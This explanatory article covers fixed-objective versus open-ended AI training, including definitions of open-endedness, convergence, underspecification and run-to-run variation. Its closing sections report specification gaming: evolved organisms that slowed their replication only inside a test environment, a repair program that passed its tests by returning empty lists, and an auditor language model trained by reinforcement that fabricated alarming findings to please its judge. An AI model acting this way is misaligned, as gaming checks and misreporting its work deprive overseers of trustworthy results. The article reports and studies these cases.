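# Fixed-objective and open-ended training of AI systems, and how far designers control each

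## What separates fixed-objective training from open-ended training?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their behaviour rule by rule. People build a program with many adjustable settings, and an automatic procedure called training changes the settings until the program does well. In most training, people decide beforehand how to measure this by choosing an objective, a score that the procedure pushes down (errors) or up (points won). In fixed-objective training, they choose the score before the run starts and don't change it during the run. This kind of training produces image recognisers. It is also the first stage in training large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word.

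Open-endedness research is a smaller field that grew out of attempts to reproduce biological evolution in a computer. Its researchers want a process that keeps producing new artifacts for as long as it runs. These artifacts may be creatures in a simulated world, robot controllers, tasks, programs or pictures. Designers choose the starting point and the rules of the process but don't specify what it will produce.

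A training process can have a fixed objective and still be open-ended, because fixing the objective means fixing how its products are scored, while open-endedness is a property of the sequence of products. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had a score that never changed while it played against itself, yet a leading definition of open-endedness includes the program.

### How training changes a model

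A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, and produces an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Gradient descent, the method behind almost all current AI, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

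One training step can be done by hand for a small model. The model has a single parameter θ, predicts y as θ times x, and trains on one example, x = 2 and y = 6. When θ is 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error, a common loss, is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising θ lowers the loss. Moving θ against the slope by 0.05 times its size brings θ to 1.8, the prediction to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring θ close to 3. A large network has billions of parameters, but each step has the same form.

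In practice, the procedure lowers the average loss over many examples. The training distribution is how often each kind of example appears. A model can have a very low average loss and still do badly on cases that are rare in that distribution.

AlphaGo combined several kinds of training. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, began with supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move. On positions not used in training, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time.

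Predicting experts is not the same as winning, so they went on to reinforcement learning. Here nobody supplies a right answer for each move. The network plays, and a reward arrives: in AlphaGo +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one, and nothing before the end. The update to the parameters ρ is proportional to

(∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ) · z

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the move a it made in position s, and z is the final result. After a win, this makes every move of the game somewhat more likely in future; after a loss, somewhat less. Good moves in lost games suffer along with the bad ones, and only over many games does the difference come out. The resulting network beat the one that imitated experts in more than 80% of their games.

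Another network had to estimate from a position who would win, and its results show how much the training distribution matters. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it largely memorised them, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share one outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then used the same loss function to train it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself. The two errors were then 0.226 and 0.234.

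Evolutionary search does not use gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly changed copies, scores them on a measure called fitness, lets the better ones reproduce, and repeats. If the fitness measure is fixed, this is also fixed-objective training, and it ends in much the same way. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observe in *Open-endedness* that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck. So the choice between gradients and evolution does not determine whether a process is open-ended, even though the idea of open-endedness came from evolution.

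### What designers want and what the algorithm rewards

People use a system's "goal" loosely to mean several things that can differ. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) separates three levels. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including what they would never think to say, such as that nobody should get hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressure that the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are what a trained agent comes to pursue, if the process produces agents capable of learning.

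In fixed-objective training, the explicit incentive is usually a fairly direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, designers who want a good classifier reward accuracy. The translation can be bad, but designers can inspect it. In open-ended training, the explicit incentive is more of a bet that certain pressures will produce what the designers hope for, along with many other things.

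Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution. Suppose somebody had started evolution in order to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which doesn't require intelligence, since bacteria have done both for billions of years without it. Human intelligence evolved anyway, on one branch among millions. The agent incentives of humans differ from both the designer's goal and the explicit incentive. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to eat and have children, but people with birth control and cheap sugar can satisfy both desires in ways that do nothing for reproduction.

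AI safety researchers usually treat a gap between what the algorithm rewards and what the agent pursues as a hazard. Ecoffet and colleagues think that in the human case it was also a gain, since much of what people value, including justice and love, would count as waste in a society organised purely for reproduction. This is a fair point about humans, but it should give a designer little reassurance. If the outcome was good because the agents stopped pursuing what was rewarded, then the reward did not ensure that outcome, nor did it determine what the agents would pursue instead.

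### From artificial life to a definition

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of "open-ended" in discussions of intelligent machines to an argument in a 1969 text that human intellect can master an unlimited range of tasks, so a machine could continue to resemble it only by learning without limit too. The idea became a research programme in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for processor time in a shared memory. Ray wrote the first replicator by hand, and parasites then evolved, followed by other parasites that lived off them.

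Such worlds produced novelty for a while and then stopped. Their progress was also hard to measure. Mark Bedau proposed activity statistics, which track how long advantageous genes persist, and a world named Geb passed the highest grade. Yet Stanley and colleagues remark that anyone who watched these worlds could see how far they fell short of nature. Either the test measured the wrong thing or nobody had clearly defined what it should measure.

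One way out is to list the ingredients that a process needs. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four:

- An individual must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before it may reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
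- Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may cap their size or complexity.

Fitness is missing from the list on purpose. Ranking individuals against each other risks throwing out the unimpressive ancestor of something remarkable.

Soros and Stanley tested the requirement about new opportunities in Chromaria, a flat world of coloured creatures. A creature can reproduce only after it finds a spot whose colours match its own. The bodies of successful creatures stay in place, so every new colour pattern gives later creatures somewhere new to settle. In the control runs, the creatures could not sense each other, which removed those opportunities. Over 50,000 reproductions, the spread of the creatures' paths (measured as variance in position) averaged 1,273 in the normal runs of one world and 380 in the controls, and 1,579 and 625 in another world. With five runs per version, this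 is decent evidence that the interaction mattered in Chromaria. The experiment did not test the other three conditions, and Soros and Stanley do not claim that all four together would suffice.

Open-endedness can also be defined by what a process produces rather than how it works. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later generate something that observer considers new. The observer may be a person or an algorithm with some measure of difference. Under this definition, an open-ended process must produce infinitely many distinct things. They acknowledge that the definition also admits trivial cases, such as an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on, which qualifies for a naive observer. They suggest requiring a more demanding observer, but that leaves open how demanding the observer must be.

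### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, keep the observer and define "new" precisely. A system produces a numbered sequence of artifacts. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over chance.

The system is novel to this observer if:

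for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact; some still later artifact will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable if an observer who has seen more of the sequence can better predict the same artifact. A system is open-ended for an observer when it is both novel and learnable.

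Suppose that after seeing 10 artifacts, an observer expects a loss of 1.0 on artifact 20 and 1.4 on artifact 40. The later artifact is harder, as novelty requires. After the observer has seen 30 artifacts, the expected loss on artifact 40 falls to 0.9, as learnability requires. These are single comparisons, and under the definition the same must hold for every choice of t and T. Some artifact after 40 must therefore be harder still, and a later one harder again. Each artifact doesn't have to be harder than the one before it, so artifact 30 could be easy as long as something harder follows.

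Hughes and colleagues use a television showing random noise to explain why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. An observer's predictions improve while they learn the statistics of the noise, but after that, no frame is harder to predict than any other. Each frame differs from all earlier ones, but the remaining uncertainty is pure chance, which the formula averages out, so the noise fails the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the set to new, arbitrary kinds of noise, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Counting upward isn't open-ended either, because an observer who has grasped the rule can predict every later number exactly.

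The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting, and the formulas have no separate term for it. For example, a research student who follows a rival laboratory's papers does not try to predict their typeface, so a series of surprising fonts would not make the laboratory open-ended for that student. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system, so that they cannot rig the verdict.

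The definition strictly requires every additional artifact to improve every later prediction, but hardly any real observer learns that smoothly. Hughes and colleagues suggest a version in which setbacks need only be improbable. The novelty condition is lax, because difficulty can increase by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, losses that rise from 1.4 to 1.45 to 1.475 and keep rising without ever reaching 1.5 satisfy it forever.

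Others object that unpredictability is the wrong thing to track, even when combined with learnability. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with communities of language-model agents that leave written artifacts behind, found that two variants of its world had higher rates of novelty than the core version but lower complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68). Few later artifacts built on the new ones, and the extra novelty was mostly noise. This is stronger evidence against using novelty alone than against combining it with learnability.

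Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, aim at the pair. An agent could produce new and learnable behaviour indefinitely, they point out, without getting better at anything. They prefer to ask how much an agent has to know about its environment in order to earn a given average reward, and they call this quantity the bit-equivalent of the reward. For a reward level ρ it is

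B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the action, and I for mutual information, the amount that one tells about the other. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A row of ten slot machines fails, however long one plays, because naming the best of ten takes at most log 10, or about 2.3 units of information. Their positive example is an endless row of switches, each with its own unknown payoff, averaging −1. About one switch in six pays. There is always another good one to find, and each find takes new information.

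The rule for calculating the reward never changes in that example, so learning can be open-ended under this definition even when the scoring rule is completely fixed. Its proposers have so far worked out the definition only for simple choice problems of the slot-machine type.

### The score, the data and the stopping point

At least three things in a training process can be fixed or changing: the score, the tasks or data, and the stopping point. The contrast between fixed-objective and open-ended training is therefore not a single scale from classifiers to evolution.

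| System | Score | Tasks or data | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Fixed: error on labels | Fixed set of labelled images | Fixed: errors on unseen images stop falling, or a set number of steps |
| Language-model pretraining | Fixed: error in predicting the next word | Fixed collection of text | Fixed: the planned text or computing budget runs out |
| AlphaGo's self-play | Fixed: win or loss | Changing: games against earlier versions of itself | Designers choose; the score does not mark an end |
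| Picbreeder | Changing: whatever a visitor likes | Changing: a growing archive of images | None set in advance |

Picbreeder, a website from Kenneth Stanley's laboratory where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, is open in every column. The classifier and the language model are closed in every column and differ mainly in how broad their data are. AlphaGo is open in some columns and closed in others.

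Its successor AlphaZero shows the mixture in one line. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network by gradient descent on the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities produced by a search through possible continuations, and the last term keeps the parameters small. This formula stays the same throughout training, but z and π come from games that the latest version of the network has just played, so the data improve as the player does. The loss doesn't specify when training should end, and the designers stopped it after 700,000 steps.

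Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo as the artifacts. Expert humans find them novel because the program makes winning moves that professionals would hardly consider. Experts also find them learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it. Later versions still beat people who have studied the earlier ones. This argument relies on human players' results against the program rather than a measured loss curve, but it is a reasonable reading of the definition.

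Defining open-endedness relative to an observer has limits. Every game of perfect information has an optimal way to play, as Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaGo paper. An observer who knew the optimal way to play Go would find none of AlphaGo's versions novel, if novelty were measured by win rate against perfect play. An average club player would stop learning from the program early on, when its moves became too strange. Hughes and colleagues accept both consequences, and distinguish processes that stay open-ended without limit from those that do so only up to some time horizon.

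Open-ended training does not necessarily produce broad ability. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's design mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Open-ended training also does not guarantee thorough mastery of a single game. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

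Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues, then describe open-ended AI as AI that lacks a fixed objective. But the definition does not mention objectives, and AlphaGo satisfies it despite having a fixed objective. Safety arguments that assume there is no fixed objective therefore apply to Picbreeder and similar systems, but not necessarily to every system the definition covers.

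### Models trained on a fixed dataset

Foundation models are large models that companies train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models are not open-ended, for the same reason that the noisy television is not. The training data are fixed, so they follow a fixed distribution. The model learned that distribution, so it must be learnable, and an observer can learn it too. After that, nothing the model produces is harder to predict than the observer already expects.

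The argument that training on a fixed dataset is not open-ended is weak where it assumes an observer who can model the entire training set, which no human can do. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads through Wikipedia in order of difficulty. For a long while the articles are both surprising and learnable, but eventually the reader starts to forget earlier ones, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder, not easier. A broad but fixed collection can therefore look open-ended to a human for a considerable time. AlphaGo, by contrast, was judged open-ended with human experts as the observers, and would fail the test before an observer who knew perfect play. If a human were the observer in both cases, much of the difference would be one of breadth and time horizon. Hughes and colleagues partly answer this by considering narrower domains. On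 tasks that need planning, for example, they cite evidence that the models of the time struggled to produce solutions that were both new and correct.

A more defensible version of the argument concerns where the data come from. Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody could efficiently collect all the data a superhuman system would need before training it. People rarely write down how discoveries came about, including the dead ends, and which observation would be useful next depends on what the system has already produced and what its observers already know. They do not claim that a fixed dataset could never suffice, since any future system will have consumed a finite amount of data by the time anyone calls it superhuman.

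The opening premise, that the data are fixed, does not hold for an agent that gathers new data. Such an agent can run a program or carry out an experiment, get a result that was in no existing dataset, and use it to choose its next attempt. Voyager, an early example, played Minecraft. A language model proposed tasks, wrote code to carry them out, and saved the code that worked in a library for later use, but the model's parameters did not change. Any open-endedness in Voyager therefore belonged to the whole loop of model, library and game, so judging the model alone does not settle whether a system built around it is open-ended. Sheth and colleagues place many of today's systems, including language models with persistent memory and agents that modify themselves, between static and fully open-ended.

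Fresh data do not guarantee that training stays open-ended. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training. The novelty then began to level off because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network were both limited.

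## Why does training on a fixed objective settle on one mapping?

A trained model computes a mapping, a rule that gives an output for every input. When designers fix the loss and the training data, they also fix which outputs would score best on those data, before training begins. They usually don't know what those outputs are, and training may only approximate them.

### The best output for each input

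The total loss is an average over examples, so if the model is flexible enough to treat inputs separately, we can consider one input at a time. Suppose ten people label the same blurred photograph, and seven call it A while three call it B. The model has to give one output, and the best output depends on the loss function.

Take squared error first, with A coded as 1 and B as 0. If Y is the label and a is the model's output, the average loss is

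E[(Y − a)²] = a² − 2a·E[Y] + E[Y²]

This is a parabola in a, and its lowest point is at a = E[Y], the average label. The error left at that point is the variance of Y, according to the lecture notes for CS 70 (2025), a course at Berkeley. For the photograph, the best output is 0.7 and the remaining error is 0.21. More training can't remove that error, because the people who labelled the photograph disagreed.

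Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a fraction q of the labels are A and the model gives A the probability p, the loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The lowest point is therefore at p = q, the frequency of the label. Networks usually output p indirectly, through an unbounded number z called the logit, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope with respect to z is just p − q. For the photograph, q is 0.7:

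| Predicted probability of A | Loss | Slope on the logit | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.2 | Raises the prediction |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | +0.2 | Lowers the prediction |

The same holds with more than two labels. For a language model the labels are next words, so the best prediction gives each word the probability that it follows the preceding text in the training distribution.

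As *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) points out, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is 0.082 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.154 for a prediction of 0.9. Only a model with the right probabilities can reach the minimum.

Changing the loss can change which answer is best for the same labels. The average absolute error on the photograph is 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a, or 0.7 − 0.4a, which is lowest at a = 1. A designer who picks absolute error is therefore training the system to give the majority label, and its output won't reflect the three dissenting votes.

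### What convergence theory guarantees

The loss for the photograph is a convex function of the logit, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a lowest point, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches one. Simple models that compute a weighted sum of their inputs also have convex losses under squared error or cross-entropy.

Training a deep network on a fixed objective does not necessarily settle on one mapping. For a non-convex loss, the general theorems guarantee only that the slope will shrink towards zero, given some conditions on smoothness and step size, and the slope can be zero at a poor solution. Large networks train better than this weak guarantee would suggest. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that convex theory agrees well with learning-rate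 scheduling (how trainers vary the step size during a run) for large models. This helps in choosing step sizes, but it doesn't prove that a network has reached the lowest possible loss.

Limited data cause a different problem. If 60% of all people would call the photograph A, a sample of ten can easily split seven to three, and training will then push the model's output toward 70%. Most training sets have fewer than ten labels per photograph. With one label each, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%, so a sufficiently flexible model gets the lowest training loss by assigning 100% probability to the label recorded for each photograph.

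In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple case, logistic regression, which computes the logit as a weighted sum of input features. If the model has more parameters than training examples, it can classify every training example correctly, even when some labels are noise. After that, scaling up all the weights still lowers the training loss, so gradient descent makes them grow forever and the predictions become increasingly extreme. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss on new data then grows without bound. If training stops at a suitable moment, though, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data increases. Their proof chooses that moment using the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so trainers watch the loss on held-out examples instead.

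The model designers want may not be the one with the lowest training loss, and the stopping time partly determines which model they get.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into parameter changes, also affects which mapping training settles on. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 give zero loss. The slope for each weight is proportional to its input, so gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), it stops at (1, 2). Starting from (4, 0), it stops at (4.2, 0.4). Both are the zero-loss points nearest to where it started, and *Direction Matters* (2020) explains why this holds for linear regression in general. An optimiser that always moved both weights by equal amounts would go from (0, 0) to about (1.67, 1.67).

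These three models all have zero training loss, but on a new input, (1, 0), they predict 1, 4.2 and 1.67. Real optimisers differ in a similar way. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, changes which solution training favours. An optimiser's tendency towards certain solutions often helps with new data, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a guarantee.

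### Three meanings of "predetermined"

Calling the result of fixed-objective training predetermined could mean that the data and loss imply it, that the designers know it, or that every run would produce it. In general, only the first is true, and only on the training distribution.

The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x² give identical outputs at 0 and at 1. If those are the only training inputs, both functions have the same training loss, whatever the labels are. At 2, one gives 2 and the other gives 4, but the objective provides no basis for choosing between them. An agent can learn the wrong goal in the same way if two goals earn the same reward throughout training.

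Designers choose the data and the loss but can rarely write down the mapping that follows from them. They need to train a language model because nobody could list the probability of every next word after every possible text. Scaling laws help designers forecast how low the loss will go, but many mappings can have the same loss.

Whether every run produces the same mapping is something that researchers can test directly, by training the same model several times.

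### Underspecification

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A random seed is a number that determines these choices, so changing the seed produces a new run of the same design. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used such runs to study what they called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training set-up is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other settings.

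The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately. For instance, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. In their simulations, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Which fit resulted depended on the value of D at which training started.

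They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the usual test was nearly the same for every copy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Yet on average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

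The jump from 16% to 51% overstates the effect somewhat. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories, and on those categories the copies already disagreed about 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The copies also got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and two models that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. Distorted images give clearer evidence. On heavily pixelated pictures, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the figure for clean ones, and a copy's accuracy on clean pictures barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones.

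D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital with that type of camera could not use the standard test to choose the best of the ten.

A model can also fail in a new setting because the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the label in the training data, so training again with another seed would probably produce the same fault, and designers need different data to fix it. In the underspecified cases, some runs may already be good enough, but designers have to test the behaviour they care about to find them.

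### Do language models from different seeds agree?

Even a tiny change can alter where training ends up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small image network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with no other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The loss rose along a straight line from one trained network's parameters to the other's, which showed that a region of higher loss separated them. When they made the change 0.5% of the way through training instead, the loss rose much less.

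Models with different parameters can behave the same way, so studies of language models compare outputs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely the same across random seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

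Agreement on individual answers was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Models with equal accuracy can still disagree often, because they can miss different questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two models that both score 60% although only 20% of their predictions overlap. The models in PolyPythias were small by current standards and often scored near chance on the harder tests, which probably lowers their agreement.

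*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses KL divergence to compare the full next-word probabilities of models from the same collection. Up to about step 256, the models' predictions grew more alike as they all learned how common each word is overall. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and their predictions grew less alike, even though each model's loss kept falling.

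Models can all get closer to one target while getting further from each other. Suppose the right probability is 0.7 and two models both predict 0.5. Later one predicts 0.6 and the other 0.8. Each is now off by 0.1 instead of 0.2, but their predictions, which were the same, now differ by 0.2.

After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ones did not, and ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended further apart than at the start of training. This fits the derivation above, since the target is a frequency, which is hard to estimate from a few examples.

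Some abilities vary between runs in a more all-or-nothing way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took Qwen2.5 language models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further with 80 different seeds. One tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The models with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around or above that level. Resetting two layers takes less compute than training from scratch but isn't equivalent to it, so the experiment shows that such splits can happen, but not how common they are in ordinary training.

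Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in complete training runs. They tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. With some seeds, some of the smaller models never learned to. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, though at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

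Greater size therefore seems to make runs more alike, but the evidence above a billion parameters is thin and somewhat mixed:

- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. Their scores on a separate grammar test were spread over 1.6 points.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data stayed the same. Some measures, such as the HellaSwag benchmark, were fairly stable.

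Part of the difference may arise because an average over many benchmarks can stay steady while individual scores vary. Researchers rarely pay for enough runs to check this. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats with independent seeds are uncommon at this scale, citing comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. Published work gives little basis for judging how much two runs of a frontier model would differ.

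### When the model's actions decide the data

In the cases so far, the training examples would have been the same whatever the model did. In reinforcement learning the designers fix the reward, but the model's own actions decide which situations it meets. Training tries to raise the average reward

J(θ) = the sum over all trajectories τ of P(τ|θ) · R(τ)

where a trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions, R(τ) is its total reward, and P(τ|θ) is its probability when the network has parameters θ. The designers' choice of reward fixes R. But every update to θ also changes P, and with it the data. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter in an introductory course on reinforcement learning, explains that the basic method must therefore collect new experience with the latest version of the network before each update.

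In principle, the reward and the environment imply a best way to act, as the rules of Go imply perfect play. But AlphaGo's designers had no data set of perfect moves whose frequencies a network could learn.

Progress is also harder to measure. Programmers usually implement the method with a quantity they call a loss, but OpenAI warns that this loss tracks performance only at the current parameters and on fresh data. If training keeps lowering the loss on one old batch, the agent usually gets much worse. Trainers have to watch the average reward instead.

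Lecture slides from Georgia Tech list two difficulties with gathering experience this way. Successive observations resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent examples would. The agent also has to balance repeating what already works (exploitation) against trying something else (exploration).

Suppose lever A always pays 1 and lever B always pays 10, and an untrained network picks B 1% of the time. Always picking B would give the highest average reward, but in a batch of 20 tries there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the network never picks it. All the rewards in that batch then come from A. The basic update makes rewarded actions more likely, so the network becomes slightly more likely to pick A and slightly less likely to pick B. With enough tries, the network will probably pick B at some point and switch to it. A shorter run can end with a network that nearly always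 picks A, while another run with the same reward and a different random seed ends with one that picks B.

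## What do designers fail to control even when the objective is fixed?

Designers who fix the objective decide how training will score a system's behaviour, but they may still choose the wrong objective, so that a high score doesn't mean what they hoped. The explicit incentives then differ from the ideal objective. Even if the objective is right, the system may still pursue something else, in which case the agent incentives differ from the explicit ones.

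### Scoring well by doing the wrong thing

Specification gaming means scoring well on the written objective while missing what the designers wanted. In reinforcement learning it is also called reward hacking. Evolutionary search produced many early examples, and some are among the 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018).

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to move over land, so he defined fitness as average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their height into speed. Some somersaulted to keep going. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

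A researcher named Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how high their lowest block rose off the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up. Both formulas are reasonable attempts to define a jump, but the second, which ruled out motionless towers, let creatures score well by falling over.

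GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code, scores each version by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

Tests can also fail when designers use them to select which candidates survive. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose replication rate could not improve. After every mutation he measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and he deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test had become part of the selection pressure and favoured organisms that were slow only in the test. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating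 when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, but organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the run.

Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for how surprising they were, so the collection can't show how often specification gaming happens. They think it is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users. In most of these stories, someone fixed the measure and got a useful result. But one group of physicists gave up. Their energy model for carbon had allowed all the atoms to sit at the same point, and after they fixed that, the search found a structure that violated another physical law.

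### A language model that invented its findings

Language models can game a score in less visible ways, because the evaluator is often another language model reading text. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions another model to find out whether it has harmful or unintended behaviours. They first tried two rewards. One scored how concerning the audited model's behaviour looked. The other was all-or-nothing, and was used when the audited model's instructions contained a planted behaviour.

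Both rewards failed. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established, and both habits can impress a judge who reads only the transcript.

Rosu and Wang then changed the reward by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and choose the better one. They also had the auditor investigate models with nothing planted in them, which made up half of each training batch in the best version. If every model in training had a hidden problem, an auditor that always reported one would never raise a false alarm, so training would not discourage this.

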